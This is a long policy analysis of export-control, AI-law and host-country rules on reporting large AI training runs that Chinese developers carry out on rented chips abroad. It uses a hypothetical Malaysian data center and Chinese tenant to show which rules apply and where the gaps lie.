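Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three 72-chip racks. Developers do most of their training in longer number formats, in which 200 GB300s are only about as fast as 500 H100s. The threshold is therefore somewhat stricter for Nvidia's newer chips, relative to how much training they can do.

All of the larger rented clusters with known chip counts are well above the threshold. This table uses the quantities in company records and press reports, not all of which represent chips that anyone has delivered:

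| Customer and operator | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, from Megaspeed | 17,928 GB300 | 60,000 | 1,076 million | 90 |
| Tencent, from Nscale in Indonesia | about 6,000 GB300 | 60,000 | 360 million | 30 |
| Alibaba, from Megaspeed | 17,984 H200 | 15,800 | 284 million | 24 |
| ByteDance, from Nscale in Norway | about 2,000 B200 | 36,000 | 72 million | 6 |

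Small counting errors would not change the result for any of the clusters. The ByteDance cluster in Norway is the most likely to fall outside the rule, because ByteDance might be using it for video recommendations.

### A customer check for operators outside the United States

An operator cannot work out how much computing it provides to Chinese companies without knowing which of its customers are Chinese. BIS explicitly says that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This amounts to a know-your-customer requirement, and it applies to companies like Selat, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered.

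Selat's due diligence has to cover more than the facts that determine whether a license is required. For example, if a Chinese investor owns 20% of a start-up whose headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore, Selat should identify that investor, even though renting to the start-up would not necessarily require a license.

Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) summarizes the requirement as an obligation for overseas data centers serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. This due diligence is part of complying with the license requirement, and an operator that finds no Chinese customers above the threshold does not have to send the results to the US government.

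| | Remote-access rule | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not final |
| Who checks customers | Chip exporters, chip factories and data centers of any nationality | American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers |
| What they look for | Headquarters, ownership or control in China or another listed country | The identity of every foreign customer |
| What triggers a filing | Supplying chips, or changing their use, to provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies | A deal that could result in training a large model useful for cyberattacks |
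| What the US government learns | The customer, the chips and the intended use | The customer, the size and dates of the run, and how the developer protects the model |

If Selat applies for a license, BIS will learn that Lantern wants 8,000 chips in Johor and their stated purpose. That is much more than the US government knew about most of Megaspeed's business. But the license covers the chips, not each use Lantern makes of them, and Lantern might train one large model in the first year, ten small ones, or none.

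BIS could attach further conditions to a license, as it did when it made some chip sales to China depend on the recipient's customer checks. If a license required the operator to report large training runs, the reports would contain roughly the information that the 2024 proposal was meant to collect, but they would cover only the customers of operators that had applied for a license.

### Customers and chips that the rule leaves out

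The rule applies only to China and a few other countries. If a Thai, French or Emirati developer with no Chinese parent trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on a rented cluster in Japan, the remote-access provision does not apply, even if the developer rents the cluster from Alibaba. Alibaba's suppliers would have needed a license for any advanced chips they sold it since November 2023, but the developer's nationality would not add a second license requirement.

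A company can also move its headquarters. If Lantern's founders set up a new company with its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent, renting to it would not need a license on the basis of its nationality, even if the same engineers were training the same model. BIS would have a good argument that a license was needed if the real headquarters were still in Hangzhou, but a much weaker one if the company had really moved.

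If BIS is right that Huawei's Ascend chips are subject to the EAR, the remote-access rule may formally apply to them. But nobody is likely to apply for a license, and BIS cannot threaten to cut customers off from chips that Huawei supplies. BIS therefore has no practical way to enforce the rule against a Chinese developer that rents Ascend chips in Thailand or Malaysia.

Operators can also stay below the threshold. A data center could rent 700 H100s (about 11.1 million TPP) to Lantern without a license under the remote-access provision. A cluster of that size is too slow for most developers of large models but useful for smaller models and experiments.

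The cluster Huawei offered Egypt for training would avoid the rule in all of these ways. The customer is not Chinese, the chips are Ascends, and the 1,408 chips, at about 8,000 TPP each, total about 11.3 million TPP.

### Chips that were already in place

Some data centers were already providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP when BIS published the rule. They have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027. Shipments already on their way have until 21 December 2026 to finish.

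The 90-day requirement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the EAR. A license permits an export, a reexport or a transfer. If Selat has been renting chips to Lantern since 2025 and continues as before, no chip moves and neither the user nor the use changes, so it isn't obvious what the license would be for. Without one, the data center may "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off its supply of new chips than a penalty for breaking the law.

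That threat is probably enough for a company that depends on Nvidia. But Lantern's planned run takes only 36 days, so if Selat was already serving Lantern in November, the run could start in mid-December and finish before the deadline.

The position of advanced Nvidia chips therefore depends on when they changed hands, assuming that neither weapons nor military intelligence was involved:

| When | Sold to Alibaba for its own data center in Singapore | Sold to Selat in Malaysia, with Lantern as the tenant |
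|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | No license | No license |
| From then until 18 November 2026 | License | Probably no license, unless the chips were "for" Lantern |
| Since 19 November 2026 | License | License |

The legality of the older rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". It reasons that suppliers already needed a license for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies, and that the new rule covers the same companies using the same chips remotely.

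BIS could use the word "for" to argue that some of the older deals already needed a license. That argument is fairly strong if a Chinese company paid in advance for specific machines and had exclusive use of them, but weak for an ordinary rental. BIS had told the industry since 2009 that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and operators were entitled to rely on that. BIS also describes the rule as establishing "new restrictions", which would have been unnecessary if the old ones already covered every such rental.

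### Doubts about enforcement

Violations of the remote-access rule are harder to detect than smuggling because no chips are missing. To find out who is using the chips, BIS needs contracts, payment records or network data. Foreign companies hold this information, and American investigators generally cannot compel those companies to cooperate without the host government's help.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even the simpler rules have not worked very well. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the power use assumed for Lantern's cluster, that would be about 1.2 million chips, or fewer if many are newer models,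 which use more power. This is one firm's estimate, but even a tenth of that number would be more than all the chips in Megaspeed's largest orders.

Political decisions can also delay enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. According to the Associated Press, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a crisis in relations with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, a week after issuing the remote-access rule.

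BIS must enforce the rule, but it announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen anyone outside BIS write one of its rules. The rule is just as binding, but BIS may have more trouble explaining its less clear provisions. Companies also have fewer chances to ask about them. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry.

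BIS can severely punish a company once it knows what the company did. It can cut off a foreign operator's supply of new chips by putting the operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. It has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tougher license requirements for the whole country. That gives host governments a reason to investigate. Singapore and Malaysia were already investigating Megaspeed or chip shipments when the rule came out, but those inquiries concerned chips that may have left Malaysia, not the use of chips that stayed there.

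Early signs suggest that companies are taking the rule seriously. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled since BIS issued the rule. It thinks Chinese developers may now train their models in China and use foreign data centers mainly to run them. Large cloud companies and their lenders have a lot to lose from a blacklisting. A small operator with 1,000 H100s and no plans to buy more has less to lose, and BIS is less likely to notice it.

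## Does the developer or the model owe a report?

Selat may need an export license for its chips, but Western laws on large AI models apply to the company that develops or sells the model, regardless of which chips it uses or where they are. Lantern would owe the same reports whether it trained its model in Johor, Hangzhou or Frankfurt.

Only the EU has a law in force that requires developers to notify a public authority about a model because of the size of its training run. California's law starts at ten times the EU's threshold and mostly requires developers to publish documents when they release a model. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no such requirement.

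| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Size of company | Any | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California |
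| Link to the territory | The developer offers the model in the EU | Not stated | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model in New York |
| Main reports | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | Public report at release; safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Public report at release; safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

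### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to Steptoe, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

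Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, developers must count fine-tuning and the computing they use to generate artificial training text toward the total, along with the main training run. Lantern's planned run of 10^25 FLOP is exactly at the threshold, so almost any further training would take the model over it.

Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of the computation. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission.

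The two-week deadline can pass before training ends. According to a recital in the Act, developers allocate computing in advance and can therefore know early that a model will cross the threshold. Suppose Lantern signs its lease on 1 March, starts a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP the same day, and already intends to sell the model in Europe. The run would take 43 days, but the notice would be due by 15 March.

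The deadline is less clear if Lantern decides to enter the European market only after training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, so Lantern's two weeks would probably start when it commits to offering the model in the EU. That could be months after the training run.

A developer of a systemic-risk model must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The technical documents that developers must keep for the Commission cover the amount of computation and the training time, but the Act does not specifically require them to state where the chips were or who rented them out. The Commission could therefore know the size of Lantern's run without knowing that it took place in Malaysia.

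The Commission could, however, ask for information. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the powers it gained on 2 August 2026 include demanding information and documents, getting access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

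The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before these powers. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a Commission statement republished by EU Reporter (2025). In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

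### When a model is on the EU market

A developer can put a model on the EU market without opening an office there. Under the Commission's guidelines, it can do so by selling access over the internet, building the model into an app or chatbot, or uploading it to a public site for download. It doesn't need to use Alibaba's data centers in Frankfurt or Paris, and using them isn't enough to put a model on the EU market. For example, a Thai developer could train a model on Alibaba's machines in Frankfurt and sell it only in Thailand without having to notify the Commission.

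A model that a company uses only internally usually doesn't count as being on the market, but a recital to the Act says it does if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. If ByteDance trained a large general-purpose model and used it only to help its engineers in Beijing write code, it would probably have no obligations under the Act. But the Commission would have a good argument that the Act applied if ByteDance used the model to decide which European users' TikTok posts to remove.

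Many Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. An open release can bring a model under the Act even if the developer had no particular interest in Europe, because people in the EU can download it.

A developer can try to avoid this by excluding Europe from its license. Tencent's license for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model released in June 2025, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model. A French start-up could therefore have to notify the Commission about a training run in China or Malaysia that it knows almost nothing about.

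A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is large. The guidelines suggest treating a change as large if it uses more than one-third of the original training computation. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a European company could use up to 4 × 10^24 FLOP on further training without becoming the provider of a new model.

Open release also makes enforcement harder, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

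### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier models", which Goodwin (2025), another law firm, describes as broadly capable models that use more than 10^26 computing operations. As in the EU, later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Lantern's run, at a tenth of that size, would fall well below the threshold.

Some of the clusters that Chinese companies reportedly rent could reach the threshold, assuming again that the chips run at 40% of full speed. The roughly 18,000 GB300s that Megaspeed apparently ordered for Alibaba would reach it in about 65 days, and Tencent's planned 6,000 in Indonesia would take a little over six months. Lantern's 8,000 H100s would need almost a year.

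A company becomes a "frontier developer" if it has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so the law can cover it before training is finished. But it does not have to notify the state when training starts or ends. Its main duty comes at release, when it must publish a report on its website. The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, among other things (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The firm contrasts this with the EU, where developers disclose similar information directly to regulators.

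Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and include the results of their risk assessments in the release report. The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue, and the statute's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines affiliates to include companies under common control. A small AI laboratory that Alibaba controls would therefore meet the test, while an independent start-up with the same staff and model might not.

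The law also applies to models that a company never releases. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The state could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model exists, but they need not give the dates, size or location of the training run.

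Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They don't have to report a training run under this rule if no such incident occurs.

It is unclear whether SB 53 applies outside California, because the statute has no clear territorial rule. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* compares SB 53 with New York's law and suggests that it may. That is plausible for a Chinese company that sells a frontier model to Californian customers. It is much less plausible for one that trains a model in Johor, uses it in Hangzhou and has no business in California, because American courts are reluctant to let a state regulate conduct with no connection to it.

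New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act limits its territorial reach more directly, applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and has the same revenue threshold.

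One difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules, which California's law does not provide for on the same scale, so New York could require more than its statute does. Both developers and members of the public will be able to report incidents to the office, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

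California's threshold could also change. Goodwin notes that the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. If the legislature cut the threshold to the EU's level, Lantern's model could count as a frontier model, but Lantern would take on the additional duties for large developers only if it also met the revenue test.

### No federal reporting duty

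President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closest to creating a reporting duty for developers. Besides the cloud providers' training reports, it told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models above the same interim threshold, according to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The developers' reports would cover their own training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests.

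The order also called for reports from owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100s at full speed, more than twelve times the size of Lantern's cluster.

BIS surveyed some companies in 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. The system would have applied to US persons training models with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, and to those with very large clusters. Neither Lantern nor Selat is a US person, so the system would not have covered the run in Johor even if BIS had finalized it.

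BIS never finalized that proposal. Three days after revoking the 2023 order, President Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under it.

President Trump's own orders have not replaced the reports. The framework for advanced models under his June 2026 order on AI innovation and security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*) is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it would cover.

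*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. An American company that wants good relations with its government may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Lantern has much less reason to cooperate, and a framework it cannot read does not give it a legal duty.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates the order on the term "super intelligence" to 29 September 2026. The order, probably number 14434, changes a term and does not require anyone to report a training run. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House at about the same time, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

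Federal law could still override the state laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws that conflict with his policy (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14365*, 2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the law firm Proskauer says this one has no immediate effect on existing laws. Many agencies appeared to have missed the order's deadlines when Proskauer wrote.

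Congress has more power to override the states. A House draft from a Republican and a Democrat would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. There is no sign that Congress has passed either draft.

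If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws without creating a federal duty, large developers would have fewer documents to publish. The EU notice would remain, which is already the only one of these duties that applies to a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### What Chinese developers have done

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have notified the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, but notices are not public, so one could have done so without it being known. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. A Chinese model on that list would be good evidence that its developer had notified the Commission or that the Commission had designated the model, but no Chinese model is known to be on the list.

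The Commission's code of practice sets out ways to comply with the Act, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Its first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, but no Chinese company. None seems to have joined since. Meta refused to sign. Signing is optional, so a missing signature does not show that a company is breaking the law.

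Chinese developers sometimes sign international commitments. Zhipu AI, a developer in Beijing, made voluntary safety commitments alongside American and European companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. But those commitments did not require it to report its training runs to a Western government.

The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Outsiders can check this more easily than a confidential notice, but there is little sign of Chinese developers publishing summaries in the EU's format for their largest models. For models released before August 2025, they have until August 2027 to publish one.

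Many of the best-known Chinese models may simply have been too small to need a notice. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a third of the EU threshold. This design, called a mixture of experts, is common among Chinese developers, and it lets them build very large models with relatively little computing.

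It is harder to tell whether Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba said that the model had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it uses for each token. If that number is above about 46 billion, training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission now has the power to ask Alibaba for the number, but outsiders can only estimate it.

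It is unclear how a Chinese developer would respond to a demand from the Commission. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled personal data. According to the authority, the companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority then ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. That dispute was about privacy law, but a developer with no European office or assets could give the Commission the same answer.

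Alibaba would have more trouble doing so than a start-up whose only connection to Europe is a download page. It has data centers in Germany and France and many European customers, so the Commission could put pressure on it.

The state laws have produced even less evidence. New York's is not yet in force. In California, no Chinese company is known to have published a risk framework under SB 53, but none has publicly confirmed training a model above 10^26 FLOP either.

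### Large runs without a reporting duty

A developer can complete a large training run without owing any of these reports if it stays off the European market and below 10^26 FLOP, as Lantern would by selling its model only in China and Malaysia. (Those two countries may have requirements of their own.)

Larger training runs can also go unreported. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Indonesia and uses it only for its own research in Shenzhen. The EU duty does not apply to purely internal research. The company might be large enough for California's rules on internal use to apply, but the state would have trouble enforcing them if the company has no operations or customers there.

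A developer can also keep its largest model private and sell a smaller one trained on its output. If a private model with 100 billion parameters wrote a trillion tokens of training text, that would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP (running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token). Including this in the smaller model's total would add only 2% of the EU threshold. The smaller model might therefore need no notice, even though it depended on a much larger training run.

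The EU notice may arrive only when the developer decides to enter the European market, and California's public report may come only at release. A government that wants to know about a training run while it is happening therefore cannot rely on either.

### Does the cloud provider have to report?

No EU, US federal, California or New York law in force requires a cloud provider, whether Amazon or Alibaba, to report a customer's large training run merely because the provider supplied the computing. The January 2024 proposal would have created that duty for American providers. The remote-access rule can require an application for chips, but not a notice of each run.

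The AI Act defines a provider of a model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Selat does neither, so it is not a provider. If Lantern paid Alibaba Cloud's engineers to train the model and then sold it as its own, Lantern would still be the one to notify the Commission. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to report serious security incidents, but an ordinary training run is not one.

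A company can be both the cloud provider and the developer. When Alibaba trains a large enough Qwen model in its own data center and sells it in Europe, it owes the European Commission a notice as the model's developer. It would owe the same notice if it had rented the chips from Megaspeed.

California came close to regulating sellers of computing. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to ask what they wanted it for. Operators would have had to keep these records and give them to the state's attorney general on request. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, left those provisions out.

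## What host governments and Beijing require

Unlike Washington and Brussels, the host government can send inspectors into a data center, demand the operator's records and withdraw its licenses. Malaysia could therefore find out more about Lantern's run in Johor than any Western government could. But none of the measures in this table requires anyone to tell the host government about a large training run.

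| Host state | Rules for cloud providers | Measures on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Class license | Permit to export US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country |
| Singapore | Security duties for major cloud and data center providers | Prosecutions for lying to suppliers; help with US checks |
| Saudi Arabia | Registration with the communications regulator | US security and reporting conditions on chips for Humain |
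| United Arab Emirates | Security certification to serve Dubai's government | The same conditions on chips for G42 |
| Indonesia | Registration; access to data for the authorities | General promise to cooperate on export controls |
| Thailand | Duty to keep records that identify users | General promise to cooperate on export controls |

These measures come from telecommunications, cybersecurity and trade law, so they mostly show who runs a data center or where its chips go. To learn what a customer is doing, a government would usually have to ask the operator.

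### Malaysia

Cloud providers in Malaysia have needed a class license since 2022. It works much like a registration. A provider gives the communications regulator its own details and pays a fee, but does not have to list its customers.

In July 2025 Malaysia also began requiring a permit to export US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says this followed pressure from Washington to stop chips from reaching China. Selat would need a permit to send its 8,000 chips to Shanghai, but not to keep them in Johor while Lantern uses them from Hangzhou.

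The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made the same distinction on 12 November 2026, when he discussed Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that reportedly ran chips for Alibaba. He said the government had no plans to investigate. If the company had bought the chips for use in its own data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use".

Six days later Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix after all, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But Johari still focused on re-exports, saying Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules and would need to see the shipping manifests before it could act. Manifests would not help with rentals, because rented chips stay where they are.

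Malaysia may soon collect more information under a law it is considering, which would let the government monitor data centers, including their use of advanced chips. It also expects anyone planning a data center to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips. An official could work out from Selat's disclosure that 8,000 H100s can complete about ten runs of 10^25 FLOP a year. The official would not learn how many such runs, if any, Selat's customers had done, or that Lantern was a customer. Officials could learn some of this under the proposed law if "use" includes who the tenants are and what they run, but Johari did not say whether it does.

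When the remote-access rule came out, Malaysia told its industry to follow it. According to AsiaOne, Johari said on 18 November that data centers "should" comply, though the article's headline says "must". "Should" is probably more accurate, since he did not point to any Malaysian law that would punish a data center for breaking the American rule. He said the government would inform all 117 approved data center projects once it knew what the rule required, and would ask Washington to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties. He expected US authorities, not Malaysian ones, to carry out the more extensive customer checks.

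Tan reports that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority planned to advise every data center operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that the United States blacklisted on 23 November. The trade ministry added that only two of them, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian entities.

An operator has good reason to follow this advice even if it is not legally binding, because a company that keeps serving a blacklisted tenant could be blacklisted itself. But the advice covers only seven names, which include Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex but not the Alibaba companies that run cloud regions in Johor and Kuala Lumpur. Lantern would not be affected either.

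Malaysia had also made a broader promise to cooperate on export controls in an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. The agreement has been in doubt since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had led Malaysia to negotiate it. Even if the agreement were fully in force, that promise would not oblige Malaysia to report what data center customers are training.

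### Singapore

Singapore's government has been clearer than Malaysia's about what it will and won't do to help the United States. On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was willing to facilitate US checks if Washington had concerns about how chips were being used. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026), he also said that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls but would ensure that businesses complied with them.

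Those last two statements are hard to reconcile, but Singapore's past cases suggest what he may have meant. Renting chips to a Chinese company is not in itself an offense in Singapore, but lying to a supplier can be fraud. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. Megaspeed is part of a larger investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases, according to Ng (2026), *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

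This gives the remote-access rule some indirect force in Singapore. Suppliers now have to ask whether a data center will serve Chinese companies, and a buyer who answers falsely may be committing a crime under Singaporean law. If Selat were in Singapore and told its supplier the truth about Lantern, it would not be committing that crime, but the supplier would need an American license.

US officials have had Singapore's help at least once. The Business Times reported that American agents and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed together in June 2025. A joint visit like this can produce much better information than a chip permit, because investigators can ask to see contracts. But someone has to become suspicious first, and a run like Lantern's could finish in 36 days, which might be before anyone does.

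Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its own investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier.

Singapore's formal response to the remote-access rule was cautious. The morning after the announcement, two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how Singaporean companies could keep "trusted access" to the technology. They also said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). The rule is open for comment for 60 days from publication, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), so Singapore has until about 18 January 2027 to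 press for changes.

Singapore has a commercial reason to cooperate with Washington. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, describes a two-tier system in which local operators need licenses for new chips and Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. On 1 December a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, praised Singapore's response and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Such a standard could include customer checks or even notice of large training runs, but Helberg did not say what it would contain.

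Singapore's government may not know much about the chips in the country. On 27 November, when asked whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and trade minister, said the government had not confirmed it. A government with a running count of chip imports could have answered fairly easily, though Gan may have been avoiding a sensitive subject.

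Singapore's cloud rules would not provide the missing information. A 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act lets the government require major cloud and data center providers to meet security standards and report serious incidents, but an ordinary training run is not a serious incident. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, has mentioned a proposal by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps on reporting AI safety incidents, which would not cover ordinary training runs either.

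### Chips in return for security in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have made more specific promises to Washington because they wanted far more chips and could not get them without US licenses.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems by the time Microsoft invested in it in 2024. In May 2025 the UAE government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology. In return, it got American support for a huge data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments said they would reserve the campus's computing for American cloud companies and other approved providers.

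In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, allowing each up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. At 40% of full speed, 35,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three days. Both companies had to accept strict security and reporting requirements.

Those reporting requirements are the most likely source of a duty to tell a Western government about a training run in a foreign data center, but the Commerce Department did not publish them. They may require only chip counts and customer names, or they may also cover what the customers train.

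The conditions apply to the companies that receive the chips. Alibaba's regions in Dubai and Riyadh are not part of these agreements, so a developer that trains a model there has no obligations under them. The agreements affect Alibaba indirectly, because a Gulf government that depends on American chips has a reason to keep Chinese providers away from its most important projects, even if it lets them sell ordinary cloud services.

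The Gulf states' own cloud rules focus on security. Saudi Arabia requires providers that control data centers in the kingdom to register with its communications regulator, and sets stricter conditions for more sensitive data. In Dubai, a provider needs a security certificate before it can serve government bodies. A regulator can use these rules to identify Alibaba's partner in Riyadh and check that it protects its customers' data, but not to learn that a customer has rented 5,000 chips to train a model.

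### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia requires private online services, including foreign cloud providers that serve Indonesians, to register with its digital ministry. These services must give the authorities access to systems and data for supervision or criminal investigations. This power is broad enough that Indonesia could probably use it to ask who is renting the 6,000 chips that Tencent reportedly plans to use there, though officials would need a reason to ask.

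Thailand's Computer Crime Act requires service providers to keep records that identify their users, and traffic records for at least 90 days. Providers hand these records over on request. The law comes closest to the identification half of the American proposal, although its purpose is to help the police trace offenders.

In trade statements with Washington in 2025, both governments promised to cooperate on export controls, but neither statement set up a system for reporting on data center customers.

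### Which Chinese laws apply abroad

China's Cybersecurity Law and Counter-Terrorism Law require internet companies to check their customers' identities. This real-name system applies to services in mainland China. A foreign customer must complete real-name registration to rent Alibaba's machines in Shanghai, but these laws do not require it for machines in Singapore.

Chinese identity checks and inspections apply directly to a Thai developer that uses Huawei's new cluster in southern China for foreign customers. If the developer rents chips in Bangkok instead, Beijing would have to act through the provider's parent company.

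China's Data Security Law requires organizations to cooperate when the police or security services need data for national security or criminal investigations, and its National Intelligence Law requires them to support intelligence work. Western governments often cite the intelligence law as a reason to distrust Chinese providers. China's government replies that it does not ask companies to break local laws by handing over data from abroad.

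The statutes do not clearly limit Beijing's requests for records to data inside China, so neither side can settle the question by quoting them. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, may hold its foreign subsidiaries' billing and technical records on its own systems, so Beijing could very likely learn about a foreign customer's large computing run by asking the company. No public case shows that Beijing has done so, and its power to demand records does not by itself require companies to report every run.

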